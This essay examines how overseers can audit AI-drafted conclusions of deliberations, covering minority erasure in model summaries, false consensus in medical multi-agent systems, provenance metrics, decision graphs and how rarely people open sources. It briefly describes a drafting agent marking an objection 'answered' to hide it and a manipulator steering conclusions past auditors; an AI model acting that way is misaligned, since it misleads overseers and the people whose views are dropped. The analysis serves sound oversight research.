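### When the draft drops a minority

The conclusion is the last rewrite of what people said. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of public opinion written by 18 language models. In the study, 1,000 Americans answered each of two questions and said whether they thought their opinion differed from most people's. The summaries represented those who thought they were in the minority less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a question about tariffs and by about 0.02 for one about how AI changes life.

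These gaps are small, and the scores came from a trained model that agreed only moderately with human raters, but the direction was consistent. With a second method, which picked out unusual opinions by their content, the gaps were 0.03 and 0.04, whereas randomly chosen groups differed by at most 0.002. The two methods selected largely different people, so anyone checking whether a minority's views survived the drafting must first decide who counts as the minority.

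Dropping a minority view is one way to get false consensus, meaning apparent agreement that hides dissent or rests on copied opinions. The most detailed evidence on it comes from medicine, where developers build teams of AI agents that act as specialists, discuss a case and agree on an answer. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,600 logs from six such systems and identified ten kinds of failure by reading 720 of the logs closely. Two clinical experts then independently labelled another 360 logs. Their labels agreed well, and they found no further kinds of failure.

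Zhu and colleagues next had an AI auditor check for the ten failures at set points in the discussions of 14,400 cases, without interfering. The cases were medical exam questions, research questions and questions about images, all with known answers.

| Stage | Failure | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | An agent states a fact or describes a finding that the case doesn't support | 16.6% |
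| Reading the case | An agent answers without using the required image or other input | 4.6% |
| Discussion | The chosen specialists don't fit the question | 22.7% |
| Discussion | A "specialist" gives only generic reasoning | 42.7% |
| Discussion | Agents repeat their first views without rechecking the evidence | 98.4% |
| Discussion | Contradictory claims stay unresolved | 9.3% |
| Conclusion | A wrong majority overrides a correct minority | 5.1% |
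| Conclusion | An agent's role counts in place of evidence | 28.8% |
| Conclusion | Agents share an answer but have incompatible reasons | 5.5% |
| Conclusion | The answer changes between rounds although the facts don't | 18.5% |

The figure for ill-fitting specialists covers only systems that choose specialists for each case, and the last figure covers only cases where the auditor could compare rounds. Repetition is so common that it barely helps an overseer identify unsound decisions. The influence of high-status roles also matters for manipulation.

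In one case, the radiology agent correctly saw on an image that the ventricles were enlarged, but two other agents read them as normal, and the synthesis adopted that reading. A clinician who received only the final answer would not know that the agents had disagreed. The audit could find the correct reading because it tracked each agent's output throughout the process.

In another case, three specialists chose the same option, so a vote count would not have revealed that they had used incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes. The agent that wrote the conclusion described the conflict as a difference in terminology. Incompatible reasons of this kind appeared in 3.4% of first-round syntheses and 69.8% of third-round ones. Some of that rise may come from selection, if the cases that reach a third round are mostly ones the agents found hard.

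The rates are approximate. Zhu and colleagues checked the AI auditor against the majority vote of three medical experts on 400 instances, half of which it had flagged. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags and found six failures among the 200 unflagged instances. The auditor therefore caught about 96% of the failures in this sample, but real logs contain far more unflagged cases than flagged ones. Suppose the auditor flags a rare failure in 50 of 1,000 cases and the same error rates apply. It would correctly flag about 38 failures and miss about 28 among the other 950 cases, so it would catch only about 57% of them.

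Zhu and colleagues recommend giving clinicians the vote distribution, the dissenting reasons and any unresolved contradictions along with the answer. Their audit measured how agents behaved in groups with no human members, and it did not test whether clinicians would decide better with that material. The flood panel's decision would be harder to audit because nobody can look up the right answer. An auditor could see that a minority was outvoted and whether anyone replied to it, but not whether the minority was correct.

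### Linking each clause to its sources

An overseer could trace a conclusion more easily if every part of it came with its provenance, a record of where a claim came from and how it was changed. Zaghouani proposes recording this clause by clause. Software would split the conclusion into clauses of roughly 10 to 25 tokens (words or parts of words) and score how similar each clause is to each participant's contribution. It would also collect places where participants explicitly cite each other, and test what happens when a contribution is removed. Each clause would then have a list of likely sources and a confidence score, which the auditor could use to investigate why a clause is there and the care-home owner could use to find out what happened to her warning.

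Links from clauses to sources can't reveal what the conclusion leaves out, so Zaghouani adds two measures that start from the contributions. The software first sorts the contributions into clusters of similar views. Coverage is then

*Coverage* = Σ *w*ₖ × *m*ₖ, added up over all clusters *k*

where *m*ₖ is the highest similarity between any clause in the draft and any contribution in the cluster, and *w*ₖ is the cluster's weight. Suppose that six members of the flood panel talk about the wall and two about the drains, and that the draft's best matches are 0.9 and 0.5. With equal weights, coverage is 0.7. If the weights follow the size of each cluster, it rises to 0.8, although the draft is the same and still largely ignores the drains. An overseer should look at the lowest match as well as the total. Zaghouani suggests flagging any cluster below 0.7, with the threshold to be adjusted against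 human judgements.

Erasure looks at individual criticisms that someone has flagged as important:

*Erasure* = Σ *s*ₓ × (1 − *m*ₓ), added up over all flagged criticisms *x*

Here *s*ₓ is the importance of the criticism and *m*ₓ is its closest match in the draft. If the care-home owner's objection has an importance of 0.9 and a closest match of 0.5, it adds 0.45 to the total. A new clause about the drains that raised the match to 0.9 would cut this to 0.09. But if nobody flags her objection, it adds nothing to the total, even if the draft leaves it out.

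Both measures depend on similarity, and similar sentences can have opposite meanings. "A higher wall will stop the water from the drains" shares nearly all its words with her objection, so a draft that contradicted her might score well on coverage and erasure. A person still has to read the matched sentences side by side.

The removal test, which Zaghouani calls knockout regeneration, checks whether a contribution made any difference to the conclusion. The software removes the contribution, has the AI draft the conclusion again and compares the results. A single comparison proves little because language models produce different text from one run to the next. If a clause about drains appeared in nine of ten drafts with a participant's message and in two of ten without it, the message would have raised the clause's frequency by 70 percentage points.

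The test can also miss real influence. If two residents made the same point, removing either message may change nothing, because the other is enough to keep the clause in. An auditor would have to remove both together. Long discussions pose a harder problem, because one resident's message may have changed what others wrote the following week, and deleting it from the drafting agent's input doesn't undo that. A group made up only of AI agents could run the whole discussion again without the message, but five residents can't, because they would remember it.

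Zaghouani estimates that removal tests would add 50–60% to the cost of finding sources by similarity alone. These measures, like the rest of the proposal, are untested. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a related ledger for public participation in AI projects. The ledger is a graph of who influenced what, and users can add entries but not change old ones. The paper notes that standard documentation of AI models and datasets does not by itself connect what participants said to specific changes.

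### Transcripts, argument maps and decision graphs

All of these tools need a record, and its form determines which questions are easy to answer. A transcript preserves the exact words in order, which makes it the best evidence of what someone said. But the auditor would have to read all four weeks of it to be sure that nobody answered the care-home owner.

An argument map sorts the discussion by topic instead of by time. The idea goes back to the issue-based information system (IBIS), which the design theorist Horst Rittel developed with Werner Kunz around 1970. Its users break a discussion into issues, possible answers, and arguments for and against each answer. A hypertext version called gIBIS followed in 1988, and *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) mentions an AI facilitator built on the same scheme. On a map of the flood discussion, the objection about the drains would appear below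 the proposal to raise the wall, and the auditor could quickly see that the objection had no recorded reply.

A decision graph also records how its entries depend on each other. *BoardroomAI* (Manivannan, 2026) describes one for a person working with several AI specialists. Its entries include evidence, assumptions, constraints, claims, objections, risks and decisions. Typed links record, for example, that a claim requires a piece of evidence, or that an objection applies to the reasoning behind a claim. Suppose the panel's claim "a 3.4-metre wall is high enough" requires the old flood height of 3.1 metres. When someone replaces that figure with 3.6, the software marks the claim as out of date but does not mark unrelated claims. If a claim has two independent justifications, it remains valid until both fail.

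Some of the rules seem very well suited to the flood auditor's work. A majority can't delete an objection. Before the system can finish a decision, someone has to answer each objection, accept it as a remaining disagreement or explicitly put it off. A claim written by an AI doesn't become evidence just because other agents repeat it. In *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026), agents likewise exchange reasoning moves labelled by type and preserve their disagreements.

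Manivannan tested whether the software can find everything that a change affects. On 600 computer-generated graphs with no missing links, it found exactly the right entries every time while inspecting an average of 14.6% of all entries. When Manivannan deleted 10% of the links at random, the software still found 90.6% of the affected entries on average, but it found all of them in only 60.4% of cases. With 30% of the links deleted, it found all of them in 23.8% of cases.

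A small pilot tested AI agents on 12 invented business decisions, each with a late change such as a new constraint. When only the agents affected by the change reconsidered their parts, the system reached a valid new decision in six cases. It declined to decide in the other six because the final step hadn't received enough of the unchanged constraints and criteria. Three simpler set-ups, which either reconsidered more broadly or used a single agent, reached a valid decision in all 12 cases. Manivannan has since proposed giving the final step more information but hasn't tested this.

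Both tests used ready-made graphs, so nobody had to turn a messy conversation into a correct graph. A real panel would be most likely to lose links at that step.

| Form of record | What an auditor can find quickly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The exact words and their order | Unanswered objections are buried in the text |
| Argument map | Which arguments have no reply | Someone has to sort each remark, and may sort it wrongly |
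| Decision graph | What has to change if a fact or assumption changes | One missing link can hide an affected conclusion |

Sorting remarks has long been a problem for argument maps. A participant has to stop mid-discussion and decide whether a remark is a new issue or an argument against an existing answer. This takes effort and mostly benefits someone who reads the map months later, so people tend to stop recording their reasons. Habermolt's builders met similar reluctance when they asked users to check what their agents had written. Low and Duys observe that nobody bothers if the outcome won't change anything, and they found that getting people to come back was at least as hard as representing them faithfully.

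AI agents can take over this work. In BoardroomAI, the specialists submit labelled entries instead of essays, so they build the graph as they talk. The overseer then depends on the labels being accurate. If the agent that drafts the flood plan also marks the care-home owner's objection as "answered", the graph will show no open objection, and the auditor may not look further.

Manivannan treats the graph as the authoritative version and the text of the meeting as one way of displaying it. For an overseer, though, the transcript should be the authority and the map or graph an index to it, with every entry linked to the words it came from. The auditor could then open the entry marked "answered" and check whether anyone had mentioned the drains.

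## How often people open the sources behind a claim

An entry marked "answered" can link to the messages about the drains, but the link only helps if the auditor follows it. The chain of conditions in the first section used an invented figure of 20% for the share of records that someone opens. Researchers have measured a similar habit: how often people open the source behind a claim in an encyclopedia article, a search result or a chatbot's answer. Outside the laboratory, the rates they logged are far below 20% and far below the rates people report for themselves.

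### What people do

The largest dataset comes from Wikipedia. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English edition used references during four weeks in March and April 2019. Readers opened a cited source on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). They hovered the mouse over a footnote, which displays the reference without opening the source, on 1.4% of page views. Over the four weeks, 93% of the 24 million cited links received no clicks.

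Wikipedia readers opened sources more often from short articles than from long ones. The average click rates were 0.68% and 0.27% for articles on similar topics and with similar popularity. When an article grew substantially between October 2018 and April 2019, its click rate fell. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that people mostly turn to references when Wikipedia doesn't contain what they were looking for. This habit would work badly for an overseer, because a plan that leaves out an objection can still look complete.

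Google now places an AI-written summary above many of its search results, with links to some of the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing histories of 900 American adults from March 2025. On visits to results pages with a summary, they clicked a source in the summary 1% of the time and an ordinary search result 8% of the time. They clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

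The 1% is approximate. Pew repeated the searches in April, so some summaries may have differed from the ones people saw. It could match clicks only to the first three sources in each summary, which would make the figure too low. But when the same link appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results, Pew counted any click on it towards the summary, which would make the figure too high. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that people clicked fewer results on pages with a summary, even after accounting for the type of search and differences between users, but could not establish that the summaries were the cause.

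*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,065 active desktop users in the United States, in which a browser extension hid Google's AI summaries from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, so the summaries reduced these clicks by 38%. Hiding the summaries made no difference to how satisfied people were with their searches.

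The flood auditor will probably receive a polished summary along with the record, and the summary may make the auditor less likely to open the record. The experiment can't confirm this, because many of its participants probably found what they needed in the summary, whereas an auditor needs to know whether the summary is right.

### What people say they do

Surveys give much higher figures. In the six countries covered by the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 33% of people who had seen an AI-generated search answer in the past week said they always or often clicked through to the sources, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never. Press Gazette reports that in the Institute's 2026 survey, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often clicked through. The figure ranged from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea.

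*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response. The figure was 34% for Google searches with an AI summary. The article's subheading describes the 26% as one in four users who "say they click through", but the survey asked about intentions, and people often don't do what they say they would. The article covers a study by a publishers' association, whose members lose traffic when readers stay with the AI answer.

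### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap comes from counting different groups of people. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that only 4% of all respondents to the Institute's 2026 survey said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot. This is consistent with Press Gazette's 42%, which is a share of the 9% of respondents who used chatbots for news.

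Logs usually count page views or answers, while surveys count people. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and tracked whether they checked the citations. People checked citations on 9.8% of the answers that had any, yet 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once and could truthfully say in a survey that they check citations.

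This difference isn't enough to reconcile the Institute's 33% with Pew's 1%. If the 33% did all the clicking and saw as many summaries as everyone else, they would have clicked a source on about 3% of their visits (1% ÷ 0.33), which few people would call "often". But some of them may have been thinking of any link on the results page. Pew's figure for all links on pages with a summary is 9%, so under the same assumptions the 33% would have clicked on about 27% of their visits. Some people might well call that "often". The calculation is rough because Pew studied only Americans, but it suggests that a good part of the gap comes from people counting links other than the summary's sources.

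Memory and self-image probably explain some of the rest. The Institute warns that people may misremember what they did or give the answer that sounds responsible. People who remember seeing an AI answer may also be the ones who engaged with it, and 19% of the 2025 respondents didn't know whether they had seen one. The 2025 report describes its results as broadly in line with web-tracking data and cites Pew's study. This overstates the agreement, because Pew observed a click on a cited source in only 1% of visits.

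A city that wants to know how often its auditors open records could have the system log each opening and report the share of decisions for which an auditor opened the record. It should not rely on asking the auditors. Even the logged share would overstate how much they read, because an auditor can open a record and close it without reading it.

### Who checks, and why

Some people check nearly everything, while others check nothing. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could look anywhere for help, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199, 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and the other 54 did so for only some of the questions.

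People were less likely to check a chatbot's answer if they trusted chatbots more, and more likely to check if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot. But whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference to how often they checked. If an auditor's suspicions are no more accurate than these, records opened on a hunch will contain no more flaws than records picked at random.

These people checked far more than Pew's did, probably because the experiment put a web search button beside each question and because they knew the extension was tracking them. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened came from the chatbot's own links. An independent search could reveal that the flood height was outdated, but not that the care-home owner's objection was missing.

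Interviews with regular chatbot users in the United States and India suggest why people leave links unopened. *Where Information Comes From*, by the research organisation CNTI, reports that many of them treated visible sources as proof that an answer was accurate. One American saw no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". People did check when an answer contradicted what they already believed or when a mistake would have serious consequences. They may therefore be more likely to check claims about something as expensive as a flood wall. But a manipulator could avoid scrutiny by steering the panel towards a conclusion that the auditor already expects.

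Ding and colleagues tested how citations affect people's trust in answers. Their 303 participants saw answers with no citations, one or five. For some participants the links were relevant, and for others the software picked them at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, and trusted those with relevant links most. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduces trust, since they may have checked the answers they already doubted.

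Citations alone are a weak reason for trust. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six AI models. GPT-5 had a citation rate of 97.8% and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro had a citation rate of 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across the six models, citation rate and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship, though six models are too few to rule one out. A flood plan with a link after every sentence might reassure an auditor who opened none of the links.

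People don't always click on a source to check a claim. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. This seems to contradict Yazan and colleagues, who found that more trusting participants checked less. The Institute suggests that people may click to learn more, or may come to trust AI answers because the sources they open confirm them. In its 2026 survey, 51% of chatbot users who clicked through to news said they wanted more detail. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they wanted to verify something.

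### Whether a few checkers are enough

Someone who favours open records could accept all these low rates and reply that one careful reader is enough to raise the alarm. If each of *n* readers has a chance *p* of opening the record, and they act independently, then

chance that someone opens it = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 1% chance for each reader, this gives 9.6% for 10 readers and 99.3% for 500. The table's last two columns use less favourable assumptions. The third column assumes that half of all records are so dull or hard to find that nobody opens them, and that each reader has a 2% chance of opening any of the others, which keeps the average at 1%. The last column returns to independent readers and uses the first section's invented figures for the rest of the chain: 90% of flaws leave a mark, a reader who opens the record notices half of those, and 80% of findings change the decision. Each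 reader then has a 0.4% chance of correcting a flaw that left a mark.

| Readers | Someone opens the record | Someone opens it, if half of all records attract nobody | Someone corrects the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 29.7% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 77.9% |

The reply works fairly well for a record with hundreds of independent readers, but extra readers can't help if nobody wants to open the record or if the flaw left no trace in it. The last column is also optimistic because it assumes that readers miss flaws independently of one another, when most of them would miss a well-hidden flaw.

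Independence can also fail when the same few people do all the opening. Suppose that one person in a hundred opens every record and everybody else opens none. About 9.6% of ten-person offices would then include such a person, and the other 90.4% would never open a record, however many decisions they made. If everyone instead had a 1% chance of opening each record, every office would open roughly one record in ten.

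People seem to fall somewhere between all checking sources at the same rate and splitting into those who always check and those who never do. Yazan and colleagues' results are close to the second pattern. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of participants checked at least one of ten answers, whereas about 64% would have done so if everyone had the same 9.8% chance of checking each answer. A city with a small audit office should therefore find out whether it employs anyone who habitually opens records, because an average rate doesn't show this.

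Publishing a record doesn't guarantee that hundreds of people will read it. On Wikipedia, 83% of the articles that anyone viewed had fewer than about 300 views in four weeks. At the overall click rate of 0.29%, there is a 58% chance that someone opens at least one source in an article with 300 views. The chance that someone opens the one source behind a false claim is lower. Public Polis records have also had very few outside readers.

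If the flood panel's record stayed inside city hall, it might have ten readers, and casual reading would almost certainly not be enough to check it. If the city published it, people who live near the river would have a much stronger reason to read it than someone looking up a fact on Wikipedia. The care-home owner knows what she said about the drains and would probably look for it, so she could be more useful for checking the record than hundreds of casual readers. But she can only look for objections she knows about, and most members of the public don't know of any.

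### Readers with a duty to check

None of these rates can replace the invented 20% for an official overseer, because most of them describe people who were reading or searching for their own purposes and who lost little if a claim was wrong. Piccardi and colleagues excluded logged-in users and anyone who edited Wikipedia during the study, so their 0.29% leaves out the editors who maintain the articles, who are the readers most like overseers.

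In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students used ChatGPT's references most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. The sample is too small to establish a general rate, but the results suggest that asking people to judge accuracy isn't enough to make them open the sources. An auditor has more at stake than these students, because the auditor signs the approval and could be blamed if the wall fails.

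Medical articles on Wikipedia are a little closer to professional use because health professionals are among their readers. Maggio, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Reader engagement with medical content on Wikipedia*, found that readers of these articles were more likely than other readers to view footnotes but less likely to open the sources. They suggest that readers use the links to confirm that a claim has a respectable source, without examining the source itself. An auditor would be making the same kind of check if they saw that the flood height came from an official survey but didn't notice that the survey was old. The comparison doesn't separate doctors from students and patients, so it can't show how professionals behave.

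None of these studies measures how often auditors, clinicians and code reviewers open logs in their own work. That probably depends heavily on what their procedures require. A city, for example, could refuse to accept an auditor's approval until the auditor had opened the record and answered a specific question from it, such as which objections received no reply. With one auditor who did this every time, a record would be more certain to be opened than with 500 independent readers who each had a 1% chance of opening it, though the auditor could still miss an error.

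## What Wikipedia's visible history does to readers' trust

Opening a record may change how much an auditor trusts the decision, even if the auditor checks nothing in it. Much of the research on this effect uses Wikipedia, where anyone can open an article's full history. Seeing an article's history or the discussion behind it changes how much readers trust the article, but there is little evidence that doing so helps them tell accurate articles from inaccurate ones.

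### What Wikipedia stores and who looks at it

Whenever someone saves a change, Wikipedia stores a new version of the article along with the time and the editor's identity. Editors can add a short comment to explain the change. The history page lists every version, and readers can compare any two to see which words differ. Most articles also have a talk page, where editors discuss what the article should say.

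Experienced editors use Wikipedia's visible history to find and undo bad edits. If someone changes the date of a battle without giving a source, another editor can compare the new text with the old, look at what else that person has edited, and restore the earlier version. Kittur, Suh and Chi note in *Can You Ever Trust a Wiki?* (2008) that editors typically reverse vandalism very quickly, often within minutes. But that speed applies to damage somebody recognised, and a plausible error can stay in an article for years because no editor suspects it.

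Talk pages are closer to a deliberation record, because editors give reasons there and reply to each other. *Your Process Is Showing* (Towne, Kittur and colleagues, 2013) cites an analysis of 25 talk pages in which more than half of the posts argued for a change or asked for help with one. Just over 10% asked for information about the topic, and 7.9% cited Wikipedia's rules, generally after a serious disagreement.

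Most readers never see Wikipedia's talk pages or edit histories. Towne and colleagues asked people how often they read talk pages. In 23.6% of 1,303 responses they didn't know what talk pages were, and in another 44.6% they said "never", although most of them read Wikipedia at least a few times a week. For *Wikipedia usage survey results* (2016), riceissa asked several groups how often they looked at the talk page and the edit history, on a scale from 1 (on every page) to 5 (never). In a small sample of the American public, the averages were 4.31 for the talk page and 4.35 for the edit history. Among 179 heavy users from the other groups, mostly readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, they were 3.86 and 3.92. Notes on snurb.info from a 2009 conference describe American college students who mentioned neither page when they explained how they judged Wikipedia. People tend to overstate how often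 they open sources, so they may well overstate how often they look at these pages too.

The experiments therefore put the history or the discussion directly in front of people who would rarely have looked for it.

### Invented histories

Kittur and colleagues chose eight Wikipedia articles, four of high quality and four of lower quality. Half of each group covered controversial topics, such as abortion, and half uncontroversial ones, such as beeswax. They added a display that summarised each article's editing history. It showed how much of the text came from anonymous editors, whether the last editor was anonymous or well established, and how much the text had changed in the past day, month and year. It also had graphs of past edits, talk-page activity and reversals. They made a favourable version of the display, in which the article had become more stable over time, and an unfavourable version,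 in which it had become less stable.

The researchers recruited 127 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them seven cents for each of 433 ratings. Participants answered questions about the display and then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they felt the article belonged in a collection of trustworthy articles. They rated the same text higher with the favourable history than with the unfavourable one. A separate group of 126 people, who saw no display, gave 240 ratings that fell between the two, so the displays could both raise and lower trust.

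Participants also gave higher ratings to the high-quality articles, so they did take the article itself into account. But the effect of the display did not detectably depend on the article's quality or how controversial it was. Kittur and colleagues found this encouraging, and suggested that showing readers an article's history could reduce the widespread distrust of wikis.

This is less encouraging for an overseer, because it shows that a history display can persuade readers without informing them. Kittur and colleagues had made up the histories, so people who saw a poor article with a favourable history trusted it more because of events that never happened.

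A record helps readers to judge if it increases

*T*(good) − *T*(poor)

where *T* is the average trust that readers place in good and in poor articles. Suppose that the averages are 5 and 4 without a display and 5.5 and 4.5 with a favourable one. Trust has risen, but the difference is still 1. In the language of signal detection, the display has changed the readers' response bias and left their sensitivity as it was. An auditor who became more trusting in this way would be like the first section's more reluctant reviewer, with fewer false alarms but also fewer hits.

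The participants couldn't have done better, because the displays were unrelated to the articles' quality. Accurate histories might be more useful. The effect would probably be weaker in everyday reading, because the experiment made people study the display and asked them how trustworthy the last editor was.

The flood panel's auditor might trust the plan more if the drafting agent attached a similar chart showing six rounds of revision and no open objections, whether or not the chart was correct. Each figure in the chart should link to the messages behind it, like the entries in an argument map.

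### Real histories

*Lifting the veil* (Suh, Chi and colleagues, 2008) introduced WikiDashboard, a tool that adds charts of an article's real editing history and its editors' activity to the Wikipedia page. *So you know you're getting the best possible information* (Pirolli, Wollny and Suh, 2009) compared people who used the tool with people who saw ordinary Wikipedia pages. The tool made people rate the articles and their authors as more credible. Its effect was larger than that of any media habit or attitude the researchers measured.

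The research group's own account, PARC's *Two published studies of WikiDashboard show that transparency impacts perceived trustworthiness* (2009), reports that credibility rose both for articles that a group of sceptical Wikipedia editors had marked as doubtful and for articles that they hadn't. PARC concludes that "transparency breeds trust" and compares the reader to a car buyer, who would expect to see the vehicle's history.

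A visible history should help readers find out which articles are unreliable. If it made every article seem more credible, it would help Wikipedia more than its readers. The result may not be quite that bad, because the sceptical editors may have marked some articles for their dubious topics, and an article about astrology can be accurate. Credibility ratings alone can't show whether the articles deserved the extra trust.

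### The discussion behind an article

Towne and colleagues showed readers mock discussions between Wikipedia editors. They picked four articles that editors had both listed as controversial and given their highest quality grade: Autism, Pope Pius XII, Yasser Arafat and the extinction that ended the Cretaceous period. Each participant read a short extract, followed by one of ten discussions about it or by no discussion. One of the researchers wrote the discussions in the style of real talk pages, sometimes borrowing from them. Six of the ten contained a conflict.

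On Mechanical Turk, 566 people completed 1,348 surveys, and the researchers discarded 37 surveys from outside the United States. After answering comprehension questions, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the article belonged in a collection of high-quality articles.

| What people read with the extract | Average rating (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|
| No discussion | 1.08 |
| Discussion without conflict | 0.61 |
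| Conflict that ended in collaboration | 0.61 |
| Conflict that ended in compromise | 0.47 |
| Conflict (average of all six types) | −0.04 |
| A complaint that nobody answered | −1.13 |

The average rating across all ten discussions was 0.21, almost a point lower than when readers saw no discussion. Even a friendly exchange lowered the rating. Towne and colleagues call this a "sausage" effect, after the old remark that people lose respect for laws and sausages once they know how they are made. Extra reading time doesn't seem to explain it, because in two pilot studies a longer extract without a discussion made no significant difference.

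The participants thought the opposite had happened. When Towne and colleagues asked how reading the discussion had affected their opinion of the article, more people said it had raised it than lowered it. Only those who saw the unanswered complaint tended to realise that their opinion had fallen. People also tended to say that the discussion had raised their opinion of Wikipedia as a whole, but the only evidence for this is their own reports, which had been unreliable about the article.

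Towne and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the lower ratings. Reading an argument may make people more critical, or it may make the article look like unfinished work, which people criticise more freely. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

All four articles had the top grade, so the discussions moved readers away from the editors' assessment of quality. The same drop might have been an improvement for a bad article, but the experiment didn't include any, so it can't show whether seeing the discussion would widen the difference in trust between good and bad articles.

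The unanswered complaint had by far the largest effect, and it closely resembles the care-home owner's objection. Readers evidently notice when a complaint gets no reply, at least in a discussion they can read in a minute or two. They would be much less likely to notice one among four weeks of messages. They also react the same way whether or not the complaint is correct, so an auditor would still have to find out whether the water comes up through the drains.

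WikiDashboard raised trust, while these discussions lowered it. One possible reason is that charts of editing activity look like evidence of careful work, whereas readers of a discussion see that the editors disagreed. If the same happens with other records, an organisation that wants to appear trustworthy will prefer to publish activity charts and withhold the discussions, although an auditor needs the discussions more.

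It's uncertain how far this applies to official decisions. Towne and colleagues suggest that readers might react differently to the discussions behind a national newspaper or a federal agency's rules. A city auditor also expects a panel to argue, and might be more suspicious if it never did.

### Coloured words and trust gauges

Most readers won't study an article's edit history, so some researchers have tried to condense it into a signal people can take in at a glance. A team led by Luca de Alfaro at the University of California developed WikiTrust, which colours the background of every word in an article. According to CITRIS's *How (Much) To Trust Wikipedia*, de Alfaro wanted a simple visual guide to how reliable the information is.

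*Trust in Online Information* (Lucassen, 2013) describes a system that scores each word in a Wikipedia article. A new word's starting score depends on how long its author's earlier additions survived. The score rises each time someone edits the article and leaves the word alone. Words with low scores have a dark orange background, which fades to white as the score rises.

Survival through later edits is a reasonable clue to accuracy, but errors also survive when nobody notices them. If WikiTrust scored the flood plan, the outdated height of 3.1 metres would turn white after enough edits to the text around it, while a correct figure added on the last day might still be orange.

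*Templates and Trust-o-meters* (Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Lucassen and a colleague of a tool that colours parts of Wikipedia pages orange. People trusted pages less when they contained more orange, even though they found the tool unclear and of little use. Lucassen reports that students had difficulty working its advice into their own judgement of an article.

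Kuznetsov and colleagues then tried simpler signals. In their first experiment, 1,491 people each saw one article, usually with a short notice at the top. Some notices were warnings that Wikipedia already uses, and others were new. Of the people shown a notice, 48.5% missed it even though the survey asked about it, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

Among the rest, unfavourable notices had much more effect than favourable ones. A notice that editors disputed many of an article's references lowered trust by 1.6 points on a seven-point scale. No favourable notice measurably raised trust, not even one saying that editors disputed none of the references. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that even a reassuring notice may remind people of other things that could be wrong. The experiment may also have missed small increases, since at most a few dozen people saw each notice.

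A second experiment, with 140 people, compared seven designs and positions for a notice. About 45% of people missed even the best ones, and doubling a notice's height didn't help.

The third experiment combined several measures into one score, shown on a five-level gauge from red to green with a panel that explained it. This time the researchers pointed the gauge out to their 383 participants. The two highest levels raised trust in the article by an average of 0.95 points, while yellow and lower levels reduced it sharply, especially for controversial topics. People who had seen a Wikipedia talk page before reacted less strongly to a low score when they rated Wikipedia as a whole, perhaps because they already knew that editors argue.

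The gauge seems to have solved the problem that favourable notices had no effect, but there are two reasons for caution. Kuznetsov and colleagues measured the change by asking people how the gauge had affected their trust, and Towne and colleagues had found that people can be wrong even about whether their trust rose or fell. Kuznetsov and colleagues also assigned the scores at random, so a good article could get a red score and a poor one a green score. As in the 2008 experiment, readers followed a signal that contained no information about the article.

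### Trust and accuracy

All of these experiments measured what people believed about an article rather than how many errors they found. Lucassen came closer to measuring accuracy in an online experiment with 657 people, who each read a Dutch Wikipedia article about car engines. Some read the original and others a version with planted errors, such as a claim that V-shaped engines take up more space than other types, when they take up less. Afterwards, everyone said whether they trusted the article. People who worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby counted as experts.

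| Share of the article's concepts with planted errors | Experts who distrusted it | Novices who distrusted it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 30.2% |
| 25% | 20.7% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 28.7% | 31.0% |
| 50%, and a false definition of the topic | 35.4% | 27.3% |

The worst articles were wrong about half of the concepts they covered, but only 35.4% of the experts distrusted them, compared with 17.8% who distrusted the originals. Among the novices, 27.3% distrusted the worst articles and 30.2% distrusted the originals, so they were no better than guessing at telling the two apart. Nobody had asked the participants to look for errors, and people who were trying to find them would probably do better.

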